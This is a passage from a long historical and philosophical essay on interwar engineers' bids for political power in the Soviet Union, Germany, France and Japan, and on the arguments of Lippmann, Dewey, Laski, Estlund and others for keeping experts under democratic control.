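He later advised the ports of Amsterdam, London and Hamburg, joined the Provisional Government in 1917, and went to prison when the Bolsheviks overthrew it. A friend wrote to Lenin that his talents could be useful, and he spent much of the next decade advising the Soviet government.

Palchinsky held that nobody could evaluate a project without considering the people involved. Workers' training, managers' motivation and the living conditions of workers' families all affected whether it would succeed, so he counted them as engineering facts. He was therefore sceptical of building on a huge scale for its own sake. The planners put the world's largest steelworks at Magnitogorsk, which had neither coal nor access by ship. They put the largest hydroelectric dam on the Dnieper, in a thinly populated area with plenty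 of coal. Workers at the great construction sites often had no adequate housing for the winter, and many died of cold and disease. Palchinsky thought such losses, which Stalin accepted, were inefficient as well as unjust.

Palchinsky wanted engineers to stop waiting for technical problems from above and become active planners who would suggest where development should happen and what form it should take, according to a passage from Graham's biography that Saint-Andre quotes in *Revolt of the Engineers, Part III*. Graham attributes this ambition partly to professional pride.

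Unlike Veblen, who wanted engineers to command, Palchinsky wanted them to advise. The difference is large because no one has to obey an adviser who is wrong. Palchinsky also had a better answer than most technocrats to the charge that engineers ignore what they cannot measure, because he had visited miners' homes and counted the families. But his counts could not determine how much coal would justify keeping the families there. The miners had opinions about that, and under his approach the government would hear those opinions only if an engineer chose to report them.

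Still, Soviet citizens had no opposition party or free press, so an independent engineer was one of the few people who could tell the government that a project would kill its workers. Graham concludes that Palchinsky's hopes depended on a government willing to take advice from outside official circles, and that Palchinsky badly misjudged whether Stalin's government would do so.

### The trials

In March 1928 the state prosecutor publicly accused mining engineers from the Shakhty district of conspiring with foreign powers to sabotage the coal industry. Two senior coal officials read the news on a business trip in Europe, decided they were safe and went home, where the police arrested them. Fifty-three people stood trial in Moscow that summer, and the state executed five of them.

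Police arrested Palchinsky the same year. In May 1929 the state executed him in secret, on a charge of trying to overthrow the government and restore capitalism. The authorities alleged that he had led an organisation called the Industrial Party. Its other alleged leaders went on trial in November 1930. Leonid Ramzin, a boiler expert, and his co-defendants confessed to plotting a coup. The court condemned several of them to death, but the government commuted the sentences. Ramzin went back to designing boilers as a prisoner and won a Stalin Prize for his work in 1943, which suggests that the authorities did not take the charges very seriously.

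Vidumsky (2011) estimates in *From Inzhener to ITR* that there were about 15,000 old specialists before the arrests began. Between 1928 and 1932 the police arrested at least 2,000 engineers, according to official Soviet sources, and perhaps as many as 7,000. If nearly all of them were old specialists, the police arrested between one in eight and almost one in two of that group. Vidumsky also estimates that about 60,000 new engineers graduated over roughly the same years.

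### What Stalin was afraid of

Historians disagree about why Stalin had engineers arrested during an industrial drive that needed thousands more of them.

Kendall Bailes, whose work Vidumsky reviews, stressed the struggle for power at the top. By 1928, Stalin's main rivals were the party's Right, which opposed forcing peasants onto collective farms and was led by Nikolai Bukharin and the head of government, Alexei Rykov. Stalin could discredit them by linking them to a conspiracy of class enemies. Bailes also thought the terror was meant to discourage technocratic ideas among engineers, and in 1930 the prosecution did accuse the defendants of wanting to replace workers' rule with rule by engineers and scientists.

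Fitzpatrick agrees that the trials were useful against the Right. Rykov cited Lenin to argue that the party still needed the experts and should stop harassing them, which let Stalin portray him as soft on the bourgeoisie. But Fitzpatrick places more weight on mobilising workers for a class war, and on Stalin's belief that ignorant Communist directors had let their subordinates take control. He proposed that Communists become engineers themselves.

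The timing supports the factional explanation, since Rykov lost his post less than two weeks after the Industrial Party trial ended. But that explanation does not account for what Stalin's allies said in private. In January 1929 Lazar Kaganovich told a closed meeting of trade union leaders that a plant director was a pawn and that "the technical personnel makes the decisions". He had little reason to invent this for an audience that could not repeat it in public. Stalin then spent heavily on training replacements, which suggests that he wanted more than to embarrass Rykov.

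There is much less evidence that Stalin feared technocracy as a political programme. Vidumsky finds that Bailes failed to show that Stalin took it seriously as a threat. The old specialists had influence, and some wanted more, but they had no mass movement and nothing like Veblen's plan for a general strike. Stalin could easily have resented his dependence on engineers without believing they were about to overthrow him, and he could also have used their trials to attack Rykov.

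### A new corps of engineers

The party sent thousands of Communists and workers to college, and many more enrolled on their own, some perhaps to avoid being sent to the countryside to collectivise farms. By early 1933 about 106,000 Communists were in higher education, almost two-thirds of them studying engineering. Industry could not wait for all of them to graduate, so between 1928 and 1933 it also promoted some 140,000 workers directly from the factory floor to responsible posts.

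Most of the new engineers trained quickly and in very narrow fields. Graham once met a Soviet woman whose degree was in ball-bearings for paper mills. Officials now called engineers "engineering-technical workers", a term that also covered technicians. Vidumsky explains that engineers lost the authority to compare solutions or work out their costs, and that even minor innovations needed the planners' approval. With so little authority, they could hardly have objected to the location of a steelworks.

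From 1931 the government arrested fewer engineers and offered them better pay, housing and prestige. The surviving old specialists accepted the party's line in public and stopped criticising its social consequences. Gastev had never asked for that kind of independence, but the police arrested him in 1938 and the state executed him the following year.

Stalin said in June 1931 that the working class had to create its own technical intelligentsia that could stand up for its interests in production. Many workers gained from the policy. Fitzpatrick estimates that at least one and a half million moved into office jobs, management or full-time study during these years, and many of them would have had little chance to do so under the tsar. During the campaign against the old specialists, workers could also denounce an engineer and hope that somebody would act on it.

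But the party had taken away the engineers' independence and kept the power for itself. A worker who became a director answered to the people who had promoted him. His former workmates could not see his accounts, refuse his quotas or vote him out. Factory committees had at least been able to attempt all three in 1917. Denouncing engineers worked only while the party wanted to arrest them.

Some of the new graduates went on to govern the country. Stalin's purges of the late 1930s emptied the senior posts just as they were starting their careers, and Vyacheslav Malyshev, a former locomotive driver, became commissar of heavy industry at 37, a few years after he qualified. Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, who led the Soviet Union from 1964, had also studied engineering in the early 1930s. By Kojevnikov's account, men with this kind of education held most of the seats in the Politburo, the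 party's highest body, from the 1950s until the last years of the Soviet Union. Many of them had hardly worked as engineers, and they owed their positions to the party rather than to any test of technical skill. They favored large dams and canals, and people living on the planned reservoir sites could vote only for the party's candidate.

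## Engineers and the state in Germany, France and Japan

Most interwar engineers who wanted more power never joined a movement like Scott's. In Germany, France and Japan they looked to the state, where many of them already worked, and complained that men trained in law held the best posts. They wanted the state to put engineers in charge of planning industry, and many came to see parliament as an obstacle. In all three countries an authoritarian government eventually appointed some of them to office.

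### German engineers and the Nazi state

Members of the Association of German Engineers (VDI) had complained about their low standing since the nineteenth century. Lawyers dominated the civil service, and educated Germans tended to value philosophy and the classics above machinery. During the Depression, unemployment became a more urgent grievance. By 1932, only 20 per cent of technical university graduates were finding work as engineers, the historian Jeffrey Herf reports in *Reactionary Modernism*.

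During the First World War the state, industry and engineers had worked closely together, and many engineers wanted to make the arrangement permanent. They blamed the Weimar Republic, Germany's parliamentary democracy, for failing to do so. The Social Democrats in particular accepted the Treaty of Versailles's limits on rearmament. Writers in the VDI's journal hoped that the common interests of the state, employers and technical staff would make class conflict obsolete. If they were right, a parliament in which parties bargained for different classes would have little left to do. But rearmament was a political question, and the engineers who favoured it had an interest in the outcome because it would have created many engineering jobs.

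The historian Karl-Heinz Ludwig called this outlook the "anticapitalism of the technicians". Like Veblen, these engineers thought businessmen misused machinery for profit, but they wanted to put a strong state above the owners rather than abolish ownership. The engineer Heinrich Hardensett published one of the most polished versions in 1932. He contrasted "capitalist man", who makes goods to sell, with "technical man", who builds bridges and dams to last. He blamed capitalist man for time and motion studies, which he thought had taken the joy out of work. His two types did not account for an engineer like Taylor, who cared about labour costs.

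Some engineers had formed their own political organisations. The Reichsbund deutscher Techniker (RDT) had promoted their interests in national politics since 1918. The German Technocratic Society, founded in 1932 as part of a planned worldwide federation, wanted a socialism close to Veblen's, with production for need rather than profit. It was at most about a year old when Hitler took power in January 1933.

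Gottfried Feder, an engineer who had written some of the Nazi party's earliest economic tracts, hoped to absorb the whole profession into a "front of technology" led by the RDT. He distinguished the "creative" capital of industrialists such as Krupp and Thyssen from the "parasitic" capital of financiers, whom he identified with Jews. The distinction makes little economic sense, since steelworks need loans, but it let Feder direct engineers' resentment of profit at Jews rather than factory owners. The VDI's leaders still thought he was an economic crackpot, and Hitler, who was courting industrialists, did not want anticapitalist speeches. Feder's plan had collapsed by the end of 1933. Some RDT officials moved to the German Technocratic Society, but its ideas did not suit a government preparing for war, and the society ceased to exist in 1937.

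Fritz Todt succeeded where Feder had failed, largely because he asked engineers to change less. He was a civil engineer who had been a party member since 1923 and had built the Autobahn network. The VDI, which had about 30,000 members, had already offered to help the new government with unemployment, energy and rearmament. The regime let it survive as long as Nazis or their sympathisers led it. By 1937 Todt had cut the number of engineering organisations from 80 to 16 and put them under a central office of technology, and in 1939 he became chairman of the VDI.

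Engineers had wanted a national office for technology for years. They now had one, but neither they nor anyone else outside the dictatorship could choose its head or refuse his instructions. The government did not look after the profession especially well either. The VDI estimated in 1936 that Germany needed 4,000 more engineers, but enrolment at the technical universities fell from 17,745 in 1933 to 12,287 in 1939. The low birth rate of the First World War probably explains part of the fall. Herf also blames a regime that preferred political training to technical education and often appointed people for their opinions.

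### Reactionary modernism and the unpolitical technician

Historians once commonly thought that the Nazis hated the modern world and wanted to return to a lower-middle-class dream world without big cities, factories or banks, as Brose (1987) summarises in *Generic Fascism Revisited*. Such a goal seems unlikely to have appealed to engineers.

Herf argues that many German nationalists were reactionary modernists, who embraced modern technology while rejecting the Enlightenment's faith in reason and the liberal politics that went with it. They claimed that technology expressed the German soul and that only commerce had corrupted it. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, used this language when he praised the "steely romanticism" of the age at the Berlin motor show in February 1939. Todt described his roads as works of art that belonged to the landscape. Herf thinks engineers responded to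 such talk because their own writers had been producing it for half a century.

Herf's main evidence is *Technik und Kultur*, a journal that a smaller association of engineering graduates sent to all its members. The association had about 4,000 members in 1914 and 10,000 in 1937, when Germany had roughly 300,000 engineers, and some members must have left the journal unread. Herf concedes that perhaps a majority of engineers took no interest in these debates. He therefore shows much more about how the engineers who joined the debates talked about technology and the nation than about what most engineers believed. Before 1933, engineers joined the Nazi party at about the same rate as other Germans.

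Rohkrämer, in *Antimodernism, Reactionary Modernism and National Socialism*, doubts that there was a peculiarly German tradition of this kind. Most critics of modern civilisation in the Kaiser's Germany already accepted that the country needed modern technology. In the 1920s, he argues, some nationalists also began to accept the big industrial systems and social changes that came with that technology. On this account, the people Herf describes were more thoroughly modern than their predecessors.

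Historians have applied the same label to French admirers of efficiency, but Clarke, in *France in the Age of Organization*, objects that these historians are measuring people against an imagined, often American, standard of modernity. If the label does fit the French, Herf's argument faces a further difficulty, because France remained a parliamentary democracy until Germany defeated it in 1940. Engineers' ideas about technology and the soul therefore cannot have done much by themselves to bring a dictatorship to power.

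Albert Speer, an architect who became armaments minister after Todt died in a plane crash in February 1942, gave a different account of the technician under Hitler. In his memoirs he said he had been an unpolitical technocrat who attended to his own work and took as little notice as possible of what was happening outside it. During the war, the political scientist Franz Neumann had predicted that engineers would be among the first to break with Hitler, because their work was so rational that they would see through his propaganda.

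Herf argues that German engineers did not revolt, and that their leading spokesmen were ideologues rather than neutral functionaries. This is convincing about Todt, who spent years telling engineers that their work served Nazism, but it is less direct evidence about Speer. Still, Speer had joined the party in 1931, and the Nuremberg tribunal sentenced him to 20 years in prison, mainly for his use of forced labour. Staffing a factory with forced labourers is a political decision, even if it appears on a production schedule.

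Speer was appealing to the division between ends and means. But after 1933 Germany had no freely elected body to choose the ends, so a technician who declined to think about them left that choice to Hitler.

### French engineers from study groups to Vichy

Jean Coutrot was a French engineer and management consultant who had studied at the École polytechnique, the country's leading engineering school, lost a leg after being wounded in 1915, and run a paper company. Clarke describes him as a tireless networker in a loose movement of engineers, industrialists, trade unionists and others who wanted to organise the whole of society as efficiently as a good factory. His Paris flat had movable partitions and a gym, and his household kept files on the dishes served each day, the guests and their preferences.

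Ernest Mercier, a Polytechnique graduate who ran electricity and oil companies, had founded one of the earliest groups of this kind, Redressement français (French Recovery), in 1925. He admired American mass production and thought parliament was too slow and divided to bring it to France. His group published detailed proposals for a stronger executive and a larger role for experts, and tried to persuade politicians and businessmen to adopt them. It never won the popular following Mercier wanted and closed in 1935.

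In 1931 Polytechnique graduates started a study group called X-Crise, after the school's nickname, X, and the economic crisis. They did not agree on a programme. The economist Jacques Rueff told them in 1934 why he was still a liberal, and in 1936 the industrialist Auguste Detœuf lectured to them on the end of liberalism. The planners among them thought the economy had become too complicated to run itself. Fischman and Lendjel (2006) trace the technocratic view of the state in this period to the idea that society is a machine, whose gears someone must control and connect.

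These engineers generally thought they understood the economy better than politicians and officials trained in law. They may well have been right about some of it, as France had a long depression and its governments seldom lasted a year. But Clarke cites Kevin Passmore's finding that parliamentarians believed in competence too, by which they meant experience of life and of a profession, often law or medicine, and the breadth to judge many kinds of question. So the two sides disagreed about which kind of competence a government needs, a question that an engineer's training could not settle.

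After the German invasion, the French parliament voted full powers to Marshal Pétain on 10 July 1940. His government, based in Vichy, did not call parliament again. That August it created committees to run each industry, a system that somewhat resembled Italian corporatism. Ministers appointed the committees' members, often from the largest firms, and gave the committees power over production and raw materials. Technicians could now reorganise an industry without needing parliament's support.

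Jean Bichelonne, a Polytechnique graduate who had been close to X-Crise, did much of this work. He became minister of industrial production in 1942 and ran industry for a government that persecuted Jews and sent French workers to Germany. In June 1940, as a senior aide at the armaments ministry, he had signed the order that sent France's stock of heavy water, useful for atomic research, to Britain before the Germans could seize it. The French publisher L'Harmattan presents him as a patriot above all, whatever his later errors of judgement. He may have seen himself that way, but the public had no way to remove him from office.

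Other graduates made very different choices, so a shared training in engineering did not decide how people behaved. The Germans shot Honoré d'Estienne d'Orves, a naval officer from Polytechnique, in 1941 for his work in the Resistance. *Le choix des X*, by Baruch and Guigueno, includes the testimony of Bernard Lévi, a Jewish Polytechnique graduate under Vichy.

The prominence of experts at Vichy produced a conspiracy theory. After Coutrot died in May 1941, apparently by suicide, a story spread that he had belonged to a secret society, the Synarchy, which had plotted to put technocrats in power. Jacobin's *The Vichy Conspiracy* (2023) traces the theory to a report by the Vichy police chief, Henry Chavin. American intelligence officers investigated the affair for years. Tompkins (2018), in *Chasing Vichy's Phantasmagoria*, concludes that French propagandists invented the conspiracy.

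The legend of a secret society was partly based on fact, since many of these experts knew one another and wanted power. But they had met in study groups that published their lectures, so anyone could have read their plans. Vichy's technocrats did not need a secret society to reach office, because Pétain's government wanted people who could run industry and no longer had to submit its appointments to parliament.

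### Japanese engineers against the law graduates

Japanese engineers had the most specific grievance. Under the Civil Servant Appointment Law, only people who had passed the higher civil service examination could become vice-ministers, bureau chiefs or section chiefs. The examination covered no technical subjects, and nearly everyone who passed had studied law at Tokyo Imperial University. *Science for the Empire* (Mizuno 2008) explains that engineers entered by separate appointment and usually spent their whole careers in one section. By retirement, a law graduate might earn ten times as much as an engineer.

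Engineers, foresters and agricultural experts petitioned the government in 1918 and 1919, with little success. When officials at the agriculture ministry proposed a well-known forestry expert as a bureau chief, the minister replied that such an appointment would "destroy the bureaucratic order".

Miyamoto Takenosuke, a civil engineer in the Home Ministry, decided that petitions were not enough, and in 1920 he and eight other young engineers founded the Kojin Club as a trade union for their profession. At its height it had more than 5,000 members. Miyamoto wrote in its manifesto that engineers were creators, that capitalists and workers were equal tools in creating a technological culture, and that engineers had a responsibility to lead them. He sympathised with the poor but, Mizuno notes, wanted to manage industrial conflict rather than take a side in it.

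The club's guiding spirit was at first "democracy and trade unionism". But its members, who included elite officials, could not build a class identity on an engineering degree, and they soon began to speak for the nation instead. In 1935 they renamed the club the Japan Technology Association. Their slogan became "technological patriotism", according to Mimura's *Technocratic Visions of Empire* (2016). This was probably a better way to gain influence, because ministers could easily ignore engineers who wanted promotion, but the army needed machine tools and synthetic fuel.

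Japan's conquests then gave engineers the status that the civil service at home had refused them. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and set up a puppet state there, where officials could design institutions from scratch. They modelled its Continental Science Board largely on Soviet practice, ranked researchers above clerks, and paid them like senior civil servants. In December 1938 Miyamoto became head of technology at a new board overseeing policy in occupied China. His colleague Mōri Hideoto, a finance official, had helped to plan Manchuria's economy. Mimura dates the alliance between engineers and the reform bureaucrats from these appointments.

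The reform bureaucrats were officials who wanted the state to direct the economy and had little patience with parties, shareholders or administrative law. Their leader, Kishi Nobusuke, had himself studied law at Tokyo Imperial University. Mimura (2011) describes in *Japan's New Order and Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere* how Kishi's group launched a campaign in 1940 to replace the political parties with a single state party. Kishi also proposed to drop the examination requirement and recruit officials for their skill and practical experience, roughly as engineers had been asking since 1918.

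Kishi had a fair point about the examination, which kept people who understood steel or ships out of the posts that dealt with them. But a parliament could have changed the rules of recruitment without giving up its own powers. The government instead used the war to loosen legal control in general. From March 1943 it could issue imperial ordinances that overrode laws that hindered production. Matsumae Shigeyoshi, a government engineer, compared the ideal state to a spinning top, which stays upright only while all its force turns around the centre. On this view, opposition could only destabilise the country.

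Company owners could still resist. The Cabinet Planning Board, where many reform bureaucrats worked, complained that firms kept their best managers away from the new industrial control associations and refused to let government inspectors into factories. Kishi gave way in October 1943. Under a new law, selected munitions companies answered to the state instead of their shareholders, but they received subsidies and could decide how to meet their targets. Businessmen thus kept something like a veto over the planners, which ordinary Japanese voters did not have.

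Other officials resisted as well. Miyamoto drafted plans for a Technology Board that would unite the ministries behind a five-year plan for technology. The education and commerce ministries objected that it would intrude on their authority, and the planners had to settle for trying to coordinate more than 1,000 research institutes. By the time the board opened in 1942, Miyamoto was dead and the armed forces wanted quick results for the war.

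The reform bureaucrats were more able to advance their ideas after 1945 than before, according to a review of Mimura's book *Planning for Empire*. Kishi became prime minister in 1957, but he now needed a majority in an elected parliament. He resigned in 1960 after huge protests over a security treaty with the United States.

### Who used whom

Engineers and rulers often wanted the same things, such as new roads, more steel and fewer strikes. When they agreed, it is hard to say who was using whom, but their disagreements show this more clearly.

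In late 1941 Todt told Hitler that Germany could not win a long war and should make peace with the Soviet Union. He had good technical reasons. In 1939 Germany had produced about 27 million tons of steel, while Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States had together produced more than 100 million. Hitler ignored him, although no engineer in Germany was better placed to change a major goal.

Bichelonne had more success with Speer. In September 1943 they agreed to exempt workers in selected French factories from deportation to Germany. This spared many people, but Speer agreed because he thought they would produce more for Germany if they stayed in France. Bichelonne had found a better way to use French workers, but the goal was still production for Germany.

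Miyamoto came closest to being an engineer who set goals. The cabinet's April 1941 plan for science and technology drew on his idea of a technology built on Asian resources, with Japan permanently in the lead. He had written that whenever Chinese technology advanced by one, Japanese technology must advance by two. This was a political aim, and the Chinese had no say in it. In 1939 he had also said that developing the region would take 13 to 30 years and require lasting peace with China, but the government adopted his ambition for the empire while continuing the war.

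Todt and Miyamoto were each right about something important, but each had helped build a system in which only the men at the top had to be persuaded. A free parliament might also have ignored them, but they could have presented their figures to it publicly, and an opposition party would have had a reason to use those figures.

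## The case for keeping experts under democratic control

Interwar critics of expert rule had to deal with the fact that most voters knew very little about railways, currencies or dams. The American journalist Walter Lippmann emphasized this more than almost anyone, and the philosopher John Dewey wrote the best-known reply, though neither wanted experts to govern.

### What Lippmann thought voters could judge

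Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that representative government could not work, in either politics or industry, unless an independent body of experts made the "unseen facts" intelligible to the people who made decisions. Voters could then stop pretending to have a competent opinion about everything.

Three years later, in *The Phantom Public*, Lippmann (1925) expected even less of voters. About 1.4 million people were eligible to vote for mayor of Chicago in 1923, but only 723,000 did. Researchers interviewed thousands of the non-voters, and about a quarter said they were not interested. Lippmann sympathised, because he watched public affairs for a living and still could not form a worthwhile opinion on every question. He had never met a president or a professor who could. One school textbook described twelve problems of the city in eleven pages without suggesting how someone with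 a job and children might keep up with them.

Lippmann concluded that voters should not try to judge the merits of most questions. They can only support or oppose the people in a position to act, but they can often tell whether those people are following a settled rule or doing as they please. If a power company raises its prices, for example, a voter probably cannot work out the right price, but he can see whether the company gave notice, kept to its agreements and accepted an inquiry. When the people in office fail such tests, Lippmann thought voters should normally turn to the opposition.

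Lippmann's argument did not support technocracy, because he divided people into insiders and outsiders on each question, not into the wise and the ignorant. Scientists and car manufacturers were outsiders on most questions, which was why they "often talk such nonsense about politics". By this standard, most members of the Technate's Continental Control would have been outsiders whenever it discussed schools or steel. The Technate would also have lacked the opposition that Lippmann thought voters needed to be able to turn to.

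Lippmann's tests miss some kinds of harm. Officials who always build roads across the cheapest land are following a settled rule, but they will regularly knock down poor people's houses. Lippmann also preferred disputes to end in agreement between the parties directly involved. A railway and its union might agree to end a strike by raising fares, without consulting passengers.

### Dewey's reply

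Dewey reviewed both of Lippmann's books and accepted much of what they said about voters. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he defined a public as the people indirectly affected by other people's dealings, such as the passengers who pay for the railway's agreement. He then argued that experts should not govern on the public's behalf.

Dewey's practical argument was that experts could not rule without allies. If ordinary people were as ignorant, jealous and unstable as their critics claimed, they would hardly submit quietly to rule by intellectuals. The experts could either serve big business or share power with the masses. Dewey was too optimistic, because engineers in Italy, Germany and Japan found a third ally in authoritarian governments.

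Dewey's better argument was about knowledge. He compared the public to a person wearing a shoe, who knows that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. An engineer at a pumping station may see perfect pressure on the gauge while tenants on a top floor carry water upstairs in buckets. Dewey thought that experts who became a separate class would lose touch with the needs they were supposed to serve, and that their knowledge of public affairs would then deteriorate. Elections help prevent this because anyone who wants a majority has to find out what is bothering people.

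Experts can also ask people directly, as Palchinsky did when he visited miners' homes. But Dewey wanted people to be able to make experts pay attention, so that they would not have to rely on experts being conscientious enough to ask.

Dewey still gave experts the large role of investigating and publishing the facts. Ordinary people would judge how those facts affected their common concerns, which takes much less skill than discovering them. He thought nobody could know how well people would judge until they had information in place of secrecy and propaganda. He also pointed out that people absorb knowledge from the tools and habits around them, so a mechanic in the 1920s could talk about amperes when Isaac Newton could not have.

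Lippmann doubted that more information would help, because people already ignored most of what they had. Railways published their accounts, but hardly anyone read them except bankers, regulators and shippers. Dewey called for better public discussion and stronger local communities, but he was vague about how to get either, so he did not really solve this problem.

However, democratic oversight may be adequate if the people a railway harms can get the facts, complain, and win support from others. The rest of the public does not need to read the railway's accounts. Lippmann's own theory depends on people who complain, since he wrote that somebody must challenge arbitrary power before the public can help that person.

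### Laski on the habits of specialists

Harold Laski, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, thought that specialisation made people less fit to govern. Administrative Law Matters' *Harold Laski on Experts and Expertise* collects the main criticisms from his 1931 essay "The Limitations of the Expert". He wrote that the expert dislikes new ideas, rarely understands ordinary people, and "sacrifices the insight of common sense to intensity of experience". He also argued that experts protect their own group and become inflexible near the edges of their subject. In his view, this makes them poor leaders, because a government must constantly weigh one subject against another.

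Laski exaggerated experts' faults, as Administrative Law Matters acknowledges. Many engineers welcome new ideas, and politicians have routines and cliques of their own. But voters can replace a politician who has stopped listening. Laski wanted experts to advise but leave decisions to others.

People could want more experts in government and still want firm control over them. The Spectator's *The Expert and Democracy* (1930) expected the use of experts to be among the most important democratic experiments of the coming years, but warned that an expert might become a tyrant "if he is not kept strictly to his job".

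### Engineers who wanted outside control

Some engineers agreed with the critics. Morris Cooke, an associate of Frederick Taylor, ran Philadelphia's public works under a reform mayor who took office in 1911. Cooke thought the local electric company charged too much, but he found that many of the leading experts on electricity rates worked for the utilities. He took the company before the state's Public Service Commission, and the company eventually agreed to lower its rates.

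These experts worked for clients, so they were not the disinterested engineers Veblen had hoped for. Cooke wanted to give the public its own engineers and a regulator who would hear both sides.

In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt put Cooke in charge of the new Rural Electrification Administration, when only about one American farm in ten had mains electricity. The agency lent most of its money to cooperatives. Engineers designed the lines, and the farmers who bought the power elected the directors and could vote them out. Lippmann would probably have predicted poor attendance at the meetings, but members could attend if the service failed.

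Other technicians wanted protection from their superiors. In 1933 the American Institute of Architects suggested a minimum wage of 50 cents an hour for architectural draftsmen. Technical employees who found this insulting formed a union, the Federation of Architects, Engineers, Chemists and Technicians (FAECT), which had 6,500 members by 1934. In June 1936 architects at New York City's parks department barricaded themselves in their offices. They accused Robert Moses, the department's appointed head, and other officials of working against the union.

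The architects in New York wanted their employer to respect their union, whereas Veblen had imagined a strike that would put technicians in charge of industry. FAECT's campaigns over pay and union rights are therefore good evidence that some technicians wanted limits on management, but weaker evidence about whether they wanted the public to have power over technicians. Some FAECT officials were also communists, and their party defended a Soviet government that had stripped workers of any such power.

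### Draper and the facts that nobody could dispute

The American socialist Hal Draper, writing as Paul Temple, attacked Technocracy Inc. in *Technocracy: A Totalitarian Fantasy* (1944). Among other things, he disputed Scott's claim that technology "has swept away the human worker". Scott had cited a machine that could lay eight miles of road a day with only two men on it. Draper replied that it also needed about 35 trucks in constant attendance and a large gang of labourers to build feeder lanes.

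Scott's mistake had political consequences, because there is little reason to consult workers if industry no longer needs them. In 1933 the economist Stuart Chase, then sympathetic to the Technocrats, suggested that automation would soon leave no industrial workers to organise. A few years later, workers in the mass-production industries built powerful unions, partly through sit-down strikes.

Draper also objected to Scott's claim that all social activity must obey the laws of physics. Scott was right that no government can override the conservation of energy, but the laws of physics allow a government either to run a ferry or to close it. When Scott tried to explain politics through technology, he claimed that fascist countries, including Germany, produced their wealth mainly with human toil and hand tools, even though Germany was one of the most industrialised countries in the world.

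Technocracy Inc. refused on principle to take part in public debates, where an opponent could quickly have pointed out flaws in its claims. Its official reason, which Draper quoted in 1944, was "You can't argue with facts. All we present are facts." One of its 1938 pamphlets had claimed "mathematical accuracy" for its prediction that the price system would reach its limit around 1943.

This refusal to debate is the most damaging part of Draper's case against the movement. He was less convincing when he called its new order fascism. Technocracy Inc. had uniforms and a salute and rejected elections, but it also proposed equal incomes and an end to private ownership of industry, which neither Hitler nor Mussolini brought about. Like the technocrats, Draper was very sure of a theory he treated as science. His was the Marxist theory that the value of goods depends on the labour needed to make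 them, which most economists had abandoned long before.

### Knowing better and being in charge

Suppose the Technocrats had been right about everything. The philosopher David Estlund argues that this would still not have entitled them to govern.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out an argument that Estlund opposes: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know the answers should rule, so the elite should rule. Many democrats deny that political questions have true answers, or that only a few people know them. Estlund finds neither reply conclusive and instead disputes the premise that those who know the answers should rule.

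Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, calls the step from knowledge to a right to rule the expert/boss fallacy, and asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Similarly, if one religion were true and knowledge gave people a right to rule, its followers could rule everyone who honestly doubted it. Few people would accept that, and the same objection applies to rule by engineers.

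Experts therefore need a justification for authority beyond their expertise. Estlund thinks a claim to rule must be acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, leaving out those whose views are crazy or vicious. This is less demanding than requiring everyone's consent, which no government has, but he doubts that any group of supposed experts could pass the test.

Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe the two standard objections to epistocracy, which gives more political power to people with special competence. First, people reasonably disagree about who is competent. The Technocrats had this problem themselves: Rautenstrauch, a professor of industrial engineering, broke with Scott at the height of the movement's fame. Second, the experts may share a bias, even an unintentional one. Nearly all engineers in the 1930s were men, and a council of them might have ranked power for factories above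 running water in kitchens without noticing the bias.

A technocrat could complain that Estlund is deciding whose objections count. Estlund admits that the line between reasonable and unreasonable objections needs more work, but he points out that without such a line, a Nazi could veto any justification of government.

Estlund also needs a reason beyond fairness why democracy passes his test, because flipping a coin would be just as fair and much easier. He compares democracy to a jury trial. People should generally respect a verdict even when it is wrong, partly because evidence, cross-examination and discussion make trials better than chance at finding the truth. He thinks democratic procedures have a similar tendency, though he allows that some other procedure might be more accurate. His theory therefore depends on voters and their representatives deciding better than chance, so Lippmann's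 evidence about ignorance remains relevant.

### The technocrat's best replies

Voters, like experts in power, hold authority over other people. The philosopher Jason Brennan, quoted in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, agrees that a nutritionist may not force anyone onto a diet. But he argues that people who are ignorant or incompetent about politics should not have authority over others. The economist Bryan Caplan similarly argued that a majority bosses people just as much as a panel of economists with the power to review laws would. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund conceded that both boss people, but said that the question "What makes you boss?" can sometimes have a satisfactory answer.

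Brennan's argument is especially strong for complex systems, where one group's mistake can hurt everybody. If a badly informed majority votes to save money on a dam's spillway, a resulting flood could also drown people who voted against it.

But his argument for taking power away from incompetent people does not by itself justify giving it to engineers. Somebody also has to decide who is incompetent, and the people who lose their votes can no longer remove whoever decides. Officials in the American South, for example, used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Unelected experts also make mistakes in complex systems, or keep quiet about them, as the engineers at Nikopol did.

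A technocrat can also point out that democracies already shield some unelected officials from voters. In 1935 and 1936 the US Supreme Court, whose judges serve for life, struck down several of Roosevelt's main economic laws. Anyone who accepts such a court cannot object to technocracy merely because it would let unelected people overrule elected ones.

The court did have limits that the Technate's rulers would not have had. Its judges could decide only the cases that people brought to them, and they published their reasons. They could block a law about coal mines but had no power to run the mines. An elected president and Senate had chosen them, and Congress could impeach them.

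Central banks are closer to what the technocrats wanted, because they manage part of the economy. Congress created the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in 1913 and reorganised it in 1935 after thousands of banks had failed. The 1935 law took the Treasury secretary off its board and gave board members 14-year terms. Elected politicians made it harder for themselves to interfere, but a later Congress could reverse that choice, whereas the technocrats' plan put no legislature above the Continental Control.

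Even so, central banking is not purely technical. Higher interest rates may slow inflation, but they also help savers and hurt people who have to borrow. A legislature that leaves interest rates to experts lets them partly decide who gains and who loses.

### Where to put the dam

Leaving goals to elected bodies and methods to experts is supposed to avoid this problem. Suppose a legislature votes to protect a city from floods and supply it with electricity, and tells its engineers to find the best method. They come up with two plans that would work equally well.

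| Plan | Cost | People who must move | Other loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high dam in the lower valley | $40 million | 2,000 | Good farmland |
| Two smaller dams in the hills | $55 million | 200 | A salmon fishery |

The high dam saves $15 million, or $30 for each of the region's 500,000 taxpayers. It also forces 1,800 more people from their homes, so taxpayers save about $8,300 for each extra person who has to move. Engineers can calculate these figures, but they can't calculate whether the saving justifies the extra displacement. If they pick the high dam as the cheaper means to an agreed end, they have also decided that more villagers should lose their homes to save taxpayers money.

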